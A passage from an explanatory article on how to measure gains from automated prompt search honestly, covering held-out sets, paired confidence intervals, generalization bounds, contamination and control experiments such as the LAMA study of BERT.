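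The prompt that checks facts one at a time gained 5.2 points on the selection set but scored 2.3 points below the original on the held-out set. The prompt that judges a whole note gained 7.3 points on the selection set and 0.4 on the held-out set. Even on the 20 consultations that produced them, neither selection-set gain was distinguishable from chance. The old and new fact-checking prompts ordered only 11 selection pairs differently, and the new one ordered eight of those correctly. A split at least that uneven would happen by chance 23% of the time.

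An earlier attempt had used the same 22 consultations for feedback and selection. Its winning prompt produced false alarms on 2 of the 22 correct notes (9%). In a later test on correct notes from other consultations, it produced false alarms in 49 of 224 judgements (22%).

Fox and colleagues concluded that a new prompt should replace the old one only if it scores better on the main measure on held-out data. They adopted neither winner from August, although the new whole-note prompt scored 0.4 points higher than the original. Three runs of the original on the same held-out pairs gave scores from 53.1% to 64.9%, so a 0.4-point lead is well within the variation between runs. The rule therefore has to require a larger lead than chance would produce.

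These failures left open what the model could do under other settings, because every candidate had run with the model's reasoning switched off. When Fox and colleagues let the model reason with the winning prompt from the earlier attempt, unchanged, its score on the held-out pairs with missing facts rose from 54.6% to 66.9%. The tester therefore has to fix and report the model's settings along with the prompt.

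### What evaluators recommend

Organisations that test AI models for dangerous capabilities recommend similar divisions. They worry about underestimating a model, so they want testers to search hard for a good prompt and still get a trustworthy score.

METR, a nonprofit that carries out such tests, published example guidelines that use two sets of tasks. Testers improve the prompts, tools and training on a development suite, then run the model on a test suite. In a companion protocol, METR proposes public tasks for development and non-public ones for the test. It also suggests writing extra training tasks, in effect a third set, so that testers don't overfit to the development suite.

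METR's guidelines let testers repair some failures after seeing the test results. What they may repair depends on the kind of failure:

- A spurious failure has nothing to do with ability and has an easy fix that would work on almost any task. An example is software that cuts off part of the instructions. The tester can fix it and rerun the task, or count the run as a success.
- A real failure has no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept. The tester should try to overcome it on the development suite, but has to accept it in the test.
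- A tradeoff has an easy fix that could cause trouble on other tasks. For example, a model may check every step so carefully that it runs out of its token allowance. The tester can either treat this as spurious, or work on it in development and accept what remains in the test.

This is looser than scoring the held-out set once, but it suits METR's purpose because an unrepaired bug could make a dangerous model look safe. In a test for a latent skill, however, repairs can create a false gain. If the answer-reading software marks "Tues." as wrong and the tester corrects this only for the found prompt, that prompt's score will rise relative to the seed prompt's for a reason unrelated to calendar skill. Every repair should therefore apply to both prompts.

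METR treats a much higher score on the development suite than on the test suite as the main warning sign of overfitting, especially if the model fails in different ways on the two suites. In that case, it suggests also testing a version less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the fitting lowered the test score.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) summarised its own checklist in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* in July 2025. The summary calls for a suitable baseline, a pilot study, no data leakage, and proper treatment of differences between the development and test data. It doesn't specify how large the development and test sets should be, and it describes some of the more intuitive parts of the work as "evolving norms".

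The most specific advice comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. Its July 2026 best-practice document, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, recommends three sets with no problems in common. Testers experiment by hand on an exploratory set of perhaps two to five problems, refine prompts and settings on a tuning set of 70–80% of the problems, and use the remaining 20–30% only for the final result. The document calls tuning on the data used for the final result "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in this work.

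The network's tuning set is for both writing prompts and choosing among them, so a tester who wants separate search and selection sets has to divide it again. With 400 dates, the network's recommended percentages would leave 80 to 120 for the final test. The weekday example holds out 200 because a small gain is hard to detect with fewer. This fits the network's advice, which treats the percentages as a rule of thumb and the absolute size of the sets as more important.

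These are all recommendations. METR described its guidelines as "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses", and when it published them it had not yet carried out a full evaluation by this method or checked that its kinds of failure behave as expected. The experiments by Hu and Tang and by Fox and colleagues support the advice to report results on problems that played no part in choosing the prompt, but they did not test the network's percentages or METR's rules for repairing failures.

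### Problems the model met in training

Dividing the problems keeps the held-out ones out of the search, but they may still have been in the model's training data, which is called contamination. The found prompt may then only help the model recall answers, as with the memorised weekday of 14 July 1789. A gain on held-out problems still shows that the prompt isn't merely fitted to the search problems, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that the model has stored the weekdays of some dates, not that it can work them out.

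Contamination can also make a gain look too small. If the model already recalls the right weekday for famous dates under the seed prompt, the found prompt has less left to improve. The model that writes the prompts could also remember a held-out answer and put it in the prompt.

Evidence of contamination is usually indirect. METR tells testers to look for long verbatim quotations from existing solutions, or for a high score despite poor reasoning. A higher score than on other tasks is not enough on its own. METR recommends excluding any task where memorisation has clearly raised the score, and writing replacements if there are several such tasks.

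Zadenoori, Alhoshan and colleagues (2026) tried a more direct check in *BT-APE*, a study of prompts for classifying software requirements. They had five models continue requirements from public datasets and compared the continuations with the originals. They used Jaccard similarity, which divides what two texts share by everything that appears in either, so identical texts score 1. The averages were only 0.10 to 0.16, which suggests the models had not memorised the requirements word for word. But a model could remember the correct category of a requirement without being able to reproduce its text.

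The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends keeping questions or answers private to reduce the risk. If a program can compute the answers, as it can for the weekday of a date, the tester can also generate new problems at random. A date in the year 2613 is much less likely than 14 July 1789 to appear in the training data with its weekday, although a published perpetual calendar might include it.

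## Measuring the gain on held-out problems

The held-out gain is the found prompt's score minus the seed prompt's score, both measured on the held-out set. In the weekday example, which uses invented numbers, the score rises from 82 to 136 correct out of 200 dates, a gain of 27 percentage points.

These totals don't show which dates changed. A paired comparison does, by matching the two prompts' answers date by date:

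| | Found prompt right | Found prompt wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed prompt right | 66 | 16 | 82 |
| Seed prompt wrong | 70 | 48 | 118 |
| Total | 136 | 64 | 200 |

The found prompt turned 70 of the 200 dates from wrong to right and 16 from right to wrong. The other 114 outcomes were the same under both prompts, so the gain is (70 − 16)/200 = 27%.

Another 200 dates would give a somewhat different gain. *Disentangling Linguistic Relatedness from Task Alignment in Cross-Lingual Transfer* (2026), which compares models before and after extra training, estimates this uncertainty from the changed outcomes alone. With f problems fixed, b broken and n in total:

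standard error = √(f + b − (f − b)²/n) / n

For the 200 dates, the standard error is √(86 − 14.58)/200, or 4.2 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the gain, so it runs from about 19 to 35 points.

If the tester ignored the pairing and treated the scores as coming from two separate sets of dates, the interval would be 18 to 36. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) calls the improvement from pairing "free" because it needs no extra runs, and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) also recommends pairing in general. Pairing helps more when the two prompts agree on most problems. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a prompt found by GEPA raised Qwen3.8-27B's score on 250 held-out competition problems from 207 to 226, correcting 22 wrong answers and losing 3 right ones. The interval for this 7.6-point gain is 4.0 to 11.6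 with pairing and about 1.7 to 13.5 without it.

The formula is less reliable when few outcomes change. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such comparisons, uses an exact version of McNemar's test when fewer than 25 change. The test calculates how often a fair coin would split the changed problems at least as unevenly. Suppose the found prompt had only raised the score from 82 dates to 86, fixing 10 and breaking 6. A fair coin would split those 16 at least as unevenly 45% of the time, so the rise would be no evidence of a gain.

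The formula also assumes that the problems are independent. If the 200 dates come from only 20 years, the interval will be too narrow. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives a version of the formula for groups of related questions. A simple alternative is to calculate the gain for each year and base the interval on how much those 20 gains vary.

### Why broken problems matter

The problems that the found prompt breaks make the gain less certain. If it had reached 136 by fixing 54 dates and breaking none, the gain would still be 27 points, but the interval would narrow to about 21 to 33.

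They also raise the question of why, if the prompt brings out a calendar skill, the model now fails on dates it used to get right. Luck may be part of the reason. Suppose that under the seed prompt the model knew 62 of the weekdays and guessed the other 138. About 20 of its 82 right answers would be lucky guesses. If under the found prompt it knows 125 weekdays, including the original 62, and guesses the rest, about nine of those 20 lucky answers would now be wrong, even though the prompt had done no harm. That leaves around seven broken dates unexplained by luck.

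The prompt may instead have changed the model's bias. A prompt that makes the model say "Tuesday" more often will fix some dates that fall on Tuesday and break some that fall on other days. *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* (2026) found a similar effect in a task with two classes of online comments. Of 36 prompts, 31 measurably changed the model's accuracy on its weaker class, 14 for the better and 17 for the worse. But when both classes counted equally, no prompt was significantly better than the seed prompt, because gains on one class were offset by losses on the other. A tester can check for this in the weekday task by grouping the fixed and broken dates by their correct weekday.

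A small net gain can hide many changes in which problems the model gets right. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* uses the term churn for the total number of problems fixed and broken. In five of its nine combinations of task and model, churn was at least five times the net change. In one of these, GPT-4.1 Mini had to decide whether courtroom statements were hearsay under US law. The search replaced a one-line instruction with a six-step procedure, which raised the validation score from 76% to 96%. On 49 test problems, the new prompt fixed seven and broke six, for a net gain of one. There is much better evidence that the same model's found prompt helped in a privacy task, where it fixed ten of 38 test problems and broke none.

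Some outcomes change even when the prompt stays the same. In the same study, GPT-4o-mini solved four of 30 AIME problems with one prompt and three when the researchers ran that prompt again. On a test of instruction-following, a rerun changed one of 42 outcomes, whereas an edited prompt in a separate run changed ten. Testers can run the seed prompt twice on the held-out set and count how many outcomes change. If many do, they should run each prompt several times and compare the average score on each problem.

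The broken answers are also worth reading. In *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?*, Han and Kim (2026) used three search methods on questions about documents. Accuracy rose by 21 to 34 points, but many answers that used to contain valid citations no longer did. The new prompts led the model to reason before answering, and a 200-token limit cut off 13.9% to 47.0% of its responses before any answer appeared. With a limit of 1,024 tokens, this problem disappeared and accuracy rose further.

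Fixed answers can be misleading too. In *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps*, a GEPA prompt raised another model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, by 5.6 points on the competition problems. The paper attributes this mainly to the form of the answers. For example, the prompt asks for exact values instead of decimals, which turned near misses into matches with the answer key. The gain carried over to new problems, but it provides little evidence about mathematical ability.

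### How much of the gain survives

The retention ratio is the held-out gain divided by the gain on the problems used to find or select the prompt. In the weekday example, the found prompt raised the score on the 100 search dates from 41% to 80%, a gain of 39 points. The held-out gain was 27 points, so the retention ratio is 27/39, or 69%.

This figure is imprecise. Even if the 39-point denominator were exact, a held-out gain of 19 to 35 points would give a ratio between about 48% and 91%. Reports should also state whether the denominator comes from the search set, whose answers the prompt may contain, or from the selection set.

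Computing either gain requires the seed prompt's score on the same problems, because one set may be easier than another. In an experiment on sorting texts by sentiment, *SPLICE* (2026) reports that the found prompt scored 59.9% on validation problems and 56.3% on test problems, while the seed prompt scored 54.0% and 56.2%. The found prompt's score fell by only 3.6 points, but its gain over the seed prompt fell from 5.9 points to 0.1.

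In *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, the average gains of 7.9 points on validation and 5.2 on test for 17 edited prompts give a ratio of 66%. Individual results varied too much for this to serve as a forecast. The hearsay prompt for GPT-4.1 Mini kept a tenth of its 20-point gain, while the same model's privacy prompt gained more on the test (26.3 points) than on validation (23.3). Three prompts improved on validation and got worse on the test:

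| Task and model | Validation gain | Test gain |
|---|---|---|
| AIME, GPT-4.1 Mini | +6.2 | −3.3 |
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | +12.0 | −2.0 |
| Computer security, GPT-4o-mini | +8.0 | −1.5 |

Each test loss was a single problem, so these prompts probably did no harm, but they also showed no sign of transfer.

The ratio of test gain to validation gain is meaningless when the validation gain is close to zero. On multiple-choice questions in six subjects, GPT-4.1 Mini's average score fell by 0.7 points on validation and rose by 2.3 on the test. The ratio is about −330%, although the prompts seem to have helped slightly. Reports should therefore always give both gains alongside the ratio.

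*Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* also shows what happens when the test problems enter the search. On 64 hearsay problems, the starting prompt got 44 right (68.8%). A search that didn't use these problems produced a prompt that got 47 right (73.4%). When the researchers gave the search the same problems as feedback, the resulting prompt got 61 right (95.3%), an apparent gain of 17 problems instead of three. This was one run of an early version of the program, and the scores alone can't show whether the prompt contained answers or rules that happened to fit those problems. But the difference of 14 problems is far larger than the reruns above suggest would occur by chance.

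A low ratio may mean only that the search picked a lucky candidate, not that the prompt contains answers. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* describes two searches on the same mathematics benchmark that each gained 6.0 points in selection. GEPA chose among three candidates on 100 problems. SkillOpt, which edits a written guide instead of the whole prompt, tried 20 edits on 50 problems.

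To estimate the gain from luck alone, the researchers shifted the score differences for each problem to average zero, flipped their signs at random, and kept the best of three or 20 simulated candidates. They repeated this 20,000 times. The simulated gain exceeded 4.9 points only 5% of the time for GEPA, but exceeded 6.2 points half the time for SkillOpt. On the held-out problems, GEPA's gain fell from 6.0 points to 4.4, and SkillOpt's fell to 0.4.

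So the same selection gain was fairly good evidence in one search and almost no evidence in the other. The simulation is only a rough guide, because real candidates resemble one another and the search uses earlier results to choose new ones. The held-out gain is still the more reliable measure.

### Repeating the search

The 19-to-35-point interval describes one found prompt. It accounts for the choice of held-out dates, but not for the chance that another run of the search would have returned a different prompt. Most searches make random choices, such as which problems to look at first. A number called the random seed, which is unrelated to the seed prompt, determines these choices. Repeating the search with different random seeds shows how much the result depends on these choices.

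The held-out gain can vary a lot between runs of the same search. Hu and Tang ran each of their searches eight times. With 16 selection problems, a small Qwen model gained an average of 13.7 held-out points on a question-sorting task. The standard error was 2.9, which means that individual runs typically differed from the average by about eight points. With 256 selection problems, the average gain was 24.2 points and runs typically differed from it by only two. On a task about bank customers' queries, four of the eight runs with 16 selection problems produced prompts that scored below the seed prompt on held-out problems, although the average selection score had risen by 12.5 points. *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* reported held-out gains from 0.079 to 0.130 over three runs.

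Showing that a search method works takes several runs, but a single found prompt with a well-measured gain can support the claim that the model has a latent skill, since the other runs may just have failed to find a good prompt. Repeats are still useful for the second claim, because they show whether a disappointing result was bad luck and how hard a good prompt is to find.

Picking the best run by its held-out score brings back the selection problem that the held-out set was meant to prevent. Suppose five runs on the weekday task gain 27, 24, 8, 30 and 21 points. The average gain is 22 points, and reporting only the 30 would overstate it. In *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific*, the best of the 36 prompts beat the seed by 1.9 points on the study's main measure, but the best of 36 would gain 2.7 points by chance alone. A tester who wants to report a single prompt should choose it by its selection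 score, or test the prompt with the best held-out score on new problems.

Averaging the five runs doesn't make up for a small held-out set. All five prompts are tested on the same 200 dates, so if those dates happen to suit this kind of prompt, all five gains will be too high.

### How many held-out problems to use

The number depends on the size of the gain and on the churn. Let g be the true gain and c the share of outcomes that change, both as fractions. For an 80% chance that the 95% interval will exclude zero, the tester needs roughly

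n = 7.85 × (c − g²) / g²

Detecting a gain of five points takes about 310 problems if the prompt changes 10% of the outcomes, and about 930 if it changes 30%. Detecting a gain of ten points takes about 230 problems if 30% of the outcomes change. A test on the 200 held-out dates would easily detect a gain of 27 points but would often miss a gain of five. Hu and Tang similarly estimate that measuring gains of a few points would take a few hundred problems.

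A cruder calculation requires no guess about churn. If the tester fixes a prompt before seeing the problems, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far its score on n independent problems is likely to be from its long-run score. The probability that the two differ by ε or more is at most 2e^(−2nε²). For an error of at most 0.1 (ten points) with 95% confidence, this bound must be at most 0.05, so n must be at least ln(40)/0.02, or about 185.

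The 185 problems are enough to measure one score for a prompt of any length, however many candidates the search tried. Measuring a gain takes about 740 in the worst case, because the difference on each problem can range from −1 to 1 instead of 0 to 1, and doubling the range quadruples the number of problems needed. The paired interval usually needs far fewer because it uses the observed churn instead of assuming the worst case.

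### What the search score alone can guarantee

If labelled problems are scarce, a tester may want to use all of them in the search and trust the resulting score. A generalization bound limits how far that score could be from the prompt's score on new problems. The simplest bound comes from counting prompts.

Suppose the search chooses among M possible prompts. By Hoeffding's inequality, each has at most a 2e^(−2nε²) chance of a score that is wrong by ε or more. The chance that at least one of them does is therefore at most M times as large. The search might return exactly that prompt, so the guarantee has to cover them all. Setting the total to δ, the accepted risk of failure, and solving for n gives

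n = (ln M + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²)

With a vocabulary of V tokens and a prompt of L tokens, M is V^L and ln M is L × ln V. For 20 tokens and a vocabulary of 50,000, ln M is about 216, which is equivalent to the 312 bits counted earlier. With ε = 0.1 and 95% confidence, the search would need about 11,000 problems. With only 100, the guaranteed margin is about 105 percentage points, and the bound is called vacuous because two scores can never differ by more than 100. We should expect this, since a 20-token prompt can encode the answers to all 100 search dates.

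The count treats every string of tokens alike, including gibberish. A PAC-Bayes bound (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") instead uses a probability P for each prompt, which the tester chooses before the search uses any answers. The accepted risk δ is divided among the prompts in proportion to P rather than equally. The shares still add up to δ, but ln(1/P) replaces ln M, and it is small for a probable prompt and large for an improbable one.

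A language model can supply these probabilities. If it gives each token of a 20-token prompt a probability of about one in twenty, ln(1/P) is about 60 instead of 216, and the requirement falls from 11,000 problems to about 3,200. Gibberish would have a much lower probability and need many more problems. So would a long list of copied answers, even in plain English, because every extra word lowers the prompt's probability.

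Akinwande, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding prompt engineering may not require rethinking generalization*, applied this idea to image classifiers. Their bound, with a few extra terms from the general theorem, is

true error ≤ search error + √[(ln(1/P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1)]

They used CLIP, a model that matches images with texts and classifies an image by comparing it with one prompt for each class, such as "This is a dog" and "This is a cat". Their search built each prompt one token at a time, keeping whichever token gave the fewest errors on the search images. The language model LLaMA-7B supplied P. On CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures of ten kinds of object, the best prompts had an error of 2.3% on the search images and 2.8% on test images. A bound based on counting prompts guaranteed a true error of at most 12.8%, and using the language model's probabilities lowered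 the bound to 6.3%.

Those guarantees relied on a large collection of labelled images. With 20 images per class, the test error was 13.8%, but the bound from counting prompts was 167.5%, which is vacuous, and the PAC-Bayes bound was 63.4%. Akinwande and colleagues also had to assume that CLIP had not been trained on the search images, which they could not check because its training data is not public. If the assumption is false, the bound may not hold.

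### A test with few examples

*Prompts Generalize with Low Data* tried to get a useful bound from a few hundred examples. Gemini 2.0 Flash classified online comments as hate speech or not. When calculating P, the researchers put a short text before the prompt to make sensible prompts more probable. One such text said that the prompt was for labelling hate speech. They found another by searching separately for one that made earlier successful prompts probable. The examples used to choose such a text must be separate from those used to measure the search error, or the bound must account for the overlap.

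Most of the searches tried to minimise the bound itself, and one tried to maximise accuracy. The bounds in the table have 90% confidence.

| Prompt | Text in front | ln(1/P) | Search error | Test error | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Does this input contain hate speech?" (handwritten) | None | 39.6 | 20.0% | 14.5% | 197.7% |
| The same | Description of the task | 26.9 | 17.5% | 14.5% | 149.7% |
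| A long definition of hate speech (searched for accuracy) | Description of the task | 83.3 | 8.7% | 14.1% | 163.0% |
| "Is this message hateful or discriminatory?" | None | 44.5 | 13.3% | 14.9% | 88.2% |
| "Is this hate speech?" | Description of the task | 17.4 | 13.1% | 11.2% | 46.8% |
| "Does this statement contain hate speech? (Yes/No)" | Found by search | 28.9 | 13.3% | 10.4% | 69.5% |

The lowest bound, 46.8%, is barely below the 50% error of a coin toss, although the prompt's test error was 11.2%. The bounds are not fully comparable, because the search tested accurate prompts on more examples. When the researchers recalculated the bounds as if each prompt had been tested on 160 examples, the results ranged from 46.8% to 95.3%, and "Is this hate speech?" still had the lowest.

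The long definition had the lowest search error and one of the worst bounds. Its error rose from 8.7% on the search problems to 14.1% on the test problems, as we would expect from the theory, since the prompt is long and improbable. Two of the short prompts from searches that minimised the bound had lower test errors, which suggests that favouring natural wording may help a search. But the 95% intervals of all the test errors overlap, so the experiment doesn't establish this.

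### Why a held-out set needs fewer problems

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* proves bounds in both directions. For a vocabulary of T tokens, N search problems and any prompt of up to L tokens, its upper bound on the difference between the search score and the long-run score is

(√(8L × ln(T + 1)) + √(½ × ln(1/δ))) / √N

The lower bound shows that some dependence on prompt length is unavoidable. If L is at least N(2 − ln ε)/ln T, there is a transformer and a source of problems for which, with probability 1 − ε, some prompt of that length has a search score at least 1 − ε away from its long-run score. For 100 search problems, a vocabulary of 50,000 and ε = 0.1, this means that nine times out of ten, some 40-token prompt would solve the search problems and fail on nearly everything else. The proof uses a specially constructed transformer, so it doesn't show that an ordinary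 language model would behave this way.

The upper and lower bounds are far apart, although the paper describes the result as tight because both grow in proportion to the prompt's length. For a 20-token prompt, with an error of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the upper bound requires about 183,000 search problems, or about 9,200 per token. The lower bound rules out a general guarantee only below about 2.5 problems per token. Simply counting prompts gives the same guarantee with 11,000 problems, so the figure of 183,000 comes more from the method of proof than from any real need for so much data.

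The result in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* is not the first generalization result for prompting, although the paper also calls it that, as far as the researchers know. Akinwande and colleagues published their bounds three years earlier, *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* followed in 2025, and *On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Learners* (2026) gave another PAC-Bayes bound a few months before. The hard-prompt paper adds the lower bound to the results of the two earlier papers.

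For the same error and confidence, a fresh held-out set needs about 185 problems. It can be much smaller than the search set because its guarantee has to cover only one prompt, which the tester fixed beforehand. A bound on the search score must hold for every prompt the search could have returned, including any that scored well by luck or by storing answers, because the search picks its prompt after seeing how prompts perform on the search problems.

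These bounds are therefore of little practical use to a tester who can hold out a couple of hundred problems. They are more useful for explaining why short, natural prompts tend to transfer, and for guiding a search towards such prompts when data is scarce.

A bound of this kind limits the difference between two scores, whether both are high or both are low, but it doesn't explain why the model succeeds. The prompt that makes the model always answer "Tuesday" satisfies the bound, scoring about 14% on both the search dates and new ones. Akinwande and colleagues acknowledge that their low error bounds depend on CLIP already having learned features that some short prompt can use, and that their analysis can't account for this. Likewise, a bound could guarantee that a weekday prompt will keep scoring about 68% on new dates, but it would be the same whether the model calculated the weekdays, remembered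 them or followed a rule written in the prompt.

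## Controls for patterns learned from the search problems

A found prompt can pass a held-out test by exploiting a common answer, even if the model lacks the skill. If the task is to name the weekday of a date, a model that only guesses scores about 14%. When half the dates in both the search and held-out sets are Mondays, a prompt that tells the model to answer Monday raises its score to 50%. The gain is the same on both sets, so the retention ratio is about 100%.

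Controls measure how much a search can gain from patterns learned from the search problems. A control is a rerun of the search in which the skill cannot cause success, so any success that remains must come from somewhere else. The founding example in research on prompts is a study of how many facts BERT, an early language model from Google, had stored.

### The facts BERT seemed to know

The LAMA benchmark (2019) tests a model's memory by having it fill in a blank. Each fact consists of a subject, a relation and an object, such as Dante, place of birth and Florence. For each of 41 relations from the database Wikidata, LAMA has up to 1,000 facts and one handwritten prompt, such as "Dante was born in ___". Its creators presented a model's score as a lower bound on how many of the facts it had stored, because a better prompt might bring out more.

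Other researchers then searched for better prompts, using up to 1,000 facts per relation that do not appear in LAMA. *Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) introduced OptiPrompt, which uses learned vectors in place of words. BERT scored 31.1% with the handwritten prompts, 42.2% with AutoPrompt's and 48.6% with OptiPrompt's. If these scores were still lower bounds on what BERT had stored, it had stored over 50% more facts than the handwritten prompts had shown.

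That reading holds only if one person's birthplace can't be predicted from other people's. Zhong and colleagues checked this by predicting LAMA's facts from the search facts alone, without a language model. Always giving the most common answer for the relation scored 17.3%. A Naive Bayes classifier, which counts how often each word in a subject's name goes with each answer, scored 24.6% overall and 62.0% on manufacturers. It learned, for example, that BMW makes the BMW M Coupe and that anything with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA.

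Capital cities offer almost no such patterns, since each answer belongs to one place. The classifier scored 0.3% on those relations, and the handwritten prompts scored 68.0%, higher than every found prompt. Zhong and colleagues suspect that good prompts for capitals are rare and hard to find. The result also fits the simpler possibility that the searches gained most where there were patterns to learn.

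To test whether prompts exploit the patterns, Zhong and colleagues repeated the searches on versions of BERT that could not have stored the facts. In the random-model control, they set all the weights to random numbers. In the random-embedding control, they randomised only the vectors that represent words and kept the rest of the trained network. Averaged over the 41 relations, prompts made of learned vectors got about 17% of the facts right on the random model and about 20% with random embeddings. Nearly all the random model's successes came from repeating the most common answer. For example, it got 72.3% of continents right because 72% of the places in that part of LAMA are in Antarctica.

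AutoPrompt's prompts can exploit patterns in the answers, even though it scored 0% on the random model and about 4% with random embeddings. With the real BERT, its prompts for six relations produced the most common answer more than 95% of the time. For the positions people had held, it found "explorers voting municipal → consecrated", which made BERT answer "bishop" for everyone in the benchmark. BERT's score on that relation rose from 8.0% with the handwritten prompt to 27.2%, which is the share of bishops. To prevent this, AutoPrompt discarded prompts that contained proper nouns or correct answers, but "consecrated" is neither, so the filter didn't remove it.

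The word works on BERT because BERT has learned that bishops are consecrated. A random network has no such association, so the same search finds nothing. The random-model control can therefore show that a search exploits patterns in the search problems, but a score of zero doesn't rule this out.

An ordinary-looking prompt can also have this effect. Another search changed "has the position of" to "has the position of a". With the added "a", BERT answered "bishop" 50.9% of the time instead of 9.5%, and its score doubled to 16.1%.

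Zhong and colleagues then divided LAMA into easy and hard facts. A fact counts as easy if at least one of three models fitted to the search facts predicts it: the word-count classifier, BERT retrained from random weights, or BERT retrained from random embeddings. Retraining picked up patterns that prompts had missed. With random embeddings, for instance, retraining predicted 80.0% of manufacturers correctly, while learned prompt vectors predicted only 8.9%.

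| Prompts | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 31.1% | 41.5% | 24.3% |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2% | 68.2% | 26.7% |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6% | 75.6% | 33.0% |

On the hard facts, AutoPrompt's gain over the handwritten prompts shrinks from 11.1 points to 2.4, and OptiPrompt's shrinks by about half, from 17.5 to 8.7. Some of the answers OptiPrompt produces look like real knowledge. For example, only OptiPrompt led BERT to say that the Norwegian politician Francis Hagerup worked in Oslo, where the handwritten prompt had produced London.

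The 8.7 points may still not all reflect hidden knowledge. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that a fact counts as hard only because their three models failed to predict it, and that some other pattern might predict it. They also can't tell whether any particular BERT answer came from the answer's frequency, a clue in the name or a stored fact.

The split can also hide knowledge. BERT got 41.5% of the easy facts right with handwritten prompts, which nobody had fitted to the search facts, so it had probably learned many of them already. A prompt that overuses common answers will also make the model get some hard facts wrong even though it has learned them. With both AutoPrompt and OptiPrompt, BERT placed the Welsh mountain Snowdon in Antarctica.

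### What a prompt can memorise

These controls come from research on probes, small classifiers trained to read a property, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's internal vectors. A successful probe raises the same doubt as a found prompt, because it may have learned the task from its own training examples. To check for this, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each distinct word a random part of speech, kept it the same wherever the word occurred, and trained the probe on these made-up tags. The model can't have learned the tags, so the probe has to memorise them.

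Hewitt and Liang call the difference between the real score and the control score selectivity. A linear probe scored 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% on the real task but also 92.8% on the random tags. Its selectivity was only 4.5 points, so its real-task score is much weaker evidence about the model.

Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, applied the same test to learned vectors placed in front of the input to GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. With these vectors, GPT-2 scored 94.3% on real parts of speech and 74.5% on random ones. The selectivity of 19.8 was worse than that of either ordinary probe they tried. But the vectors did best on a second control, a GPT-2 with random weights, where a lower score is better. They scored only 13.1% on the real task, barely above the 12.6% for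 always giving the most common tag, while the ordinary probes scored 39% and 48%.

To explain the conflict, Li and colleagues tried the random tags on the random network, where the vectors scored 7.7%. The vectors could memorise arbitrary tags only with a trained network. A random network therefore underestimates what a search can store in a prompt for a real model, as AutoPrompt's zero also showed.

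Short prompts made of words seem to have much less room to memorise labels. Akinwande and colleagues repeated their search for CLIP prompts, using five tokens for each class, after randomly changing the labels on a growing share of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Accuracy fell together on the search pictures and the test pictures. If the prompts had memorised the wrong labels, accuracy on the search pictures would have stayed high.

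The experiments used different models and tasks, so they can only be compared loosely, but their results are compatible. Learned vectors can hold a large table of arbitrary answers. A search for five tokens evidently can't produce one, though five tokens could in principle encode a lot of information. The "bishop" prompt only has to convey one answer, and a single suggestive word is enough for that. A search that can't fit random labels may still learn which answer is most common, but CIFAR-10 has equal numbers of each kind of picture, so this search had no such answer to find. Akinwande and colleagues' result is also weak evidence about prompts of several hundred words, which can list examples outright.

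### Baselines for a model behind an interface

Testers can reach many current models only through a text interface, so they can't randomise the weights. They can still compare the found prompt with simple baselines and rerun the search under different conditions. The table gives invented results for the weekday task, with dates spread evenly over the week.

| Test | Seed prompt | Found prompt |
|---|---|---|
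| Original search | 41% | 68% |
| Search with shuffled answers, scored on true weekdays | 41% | 50% |
| Search on dates in an invented calendar | 14% | 15% |
| Search on a model that lacks the skill | 15% | 17% |

The simplest baseline measures the effect of answer frequency alone by giving the most common answer in the search set to every held-out problem. In the example, 19 of the 100 search dates are Tuesdays, and always answering Tuesday gets 15% of the held-out dates right.

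A found prompt can beat this baseline even if the gain did not come from skill. Suppose again that half the dates are Mondays, and that the model knows 31% of the weekdays and guesses the rest evenly, so it scores about 41%. A prompt that says to answer Monday when unsure would raise this to about 66%, well above the 50% baseline, although the model knows no more weekdays than before. The tester should therefore also count how often each answer appears under the found prompt. If the tester can choose the problems, using equal numbers of each weekday in all three sets removes this pattern.

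Running the found prompt without the problem can also expose a favoured answer. Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, did this for fact prompts by replacing the subject with "N/A", a question mark or nothing. For the relation that links a thing to its category, "science" had an average probability of 8.3% as the answer, but 52.8% under one wording. Through an interface, a tester can put "N/A" in place of the date, run the prompt many times and count the weekdays the model gives. The check doesn't work if the model asks for the missing date.

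A simple classifier trained on the search set can detect clues in the wording of the problems. As in the LAMA study, the tester can set aside the held-out problems the classifier gets right and measure the prompt's gain on the rest. For scattered dates, a classifier that counts words and numbers should do no better than guessing.

The classifier gives misleading results if it is too weak or too strong. From 100 examples, it can't learn that people with Italian surnames were often born in Italian cities, but a language model has already learned this and needs little prompting to use it. A flexible classifier trained on thousands of dates, however, might learn the calendar itself. The tester would then discard problems that require the skill, mistaking them for easy ones.

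### Searching with wrong answers

In the shuffled-answer control, the tester shuffles the weekdays among the search and selection dates and repeats the search. For example, 14 July 1789 might now be labeled a Friday. Each weekday appears as often as before, but the weekdays no longer depend on the dates.

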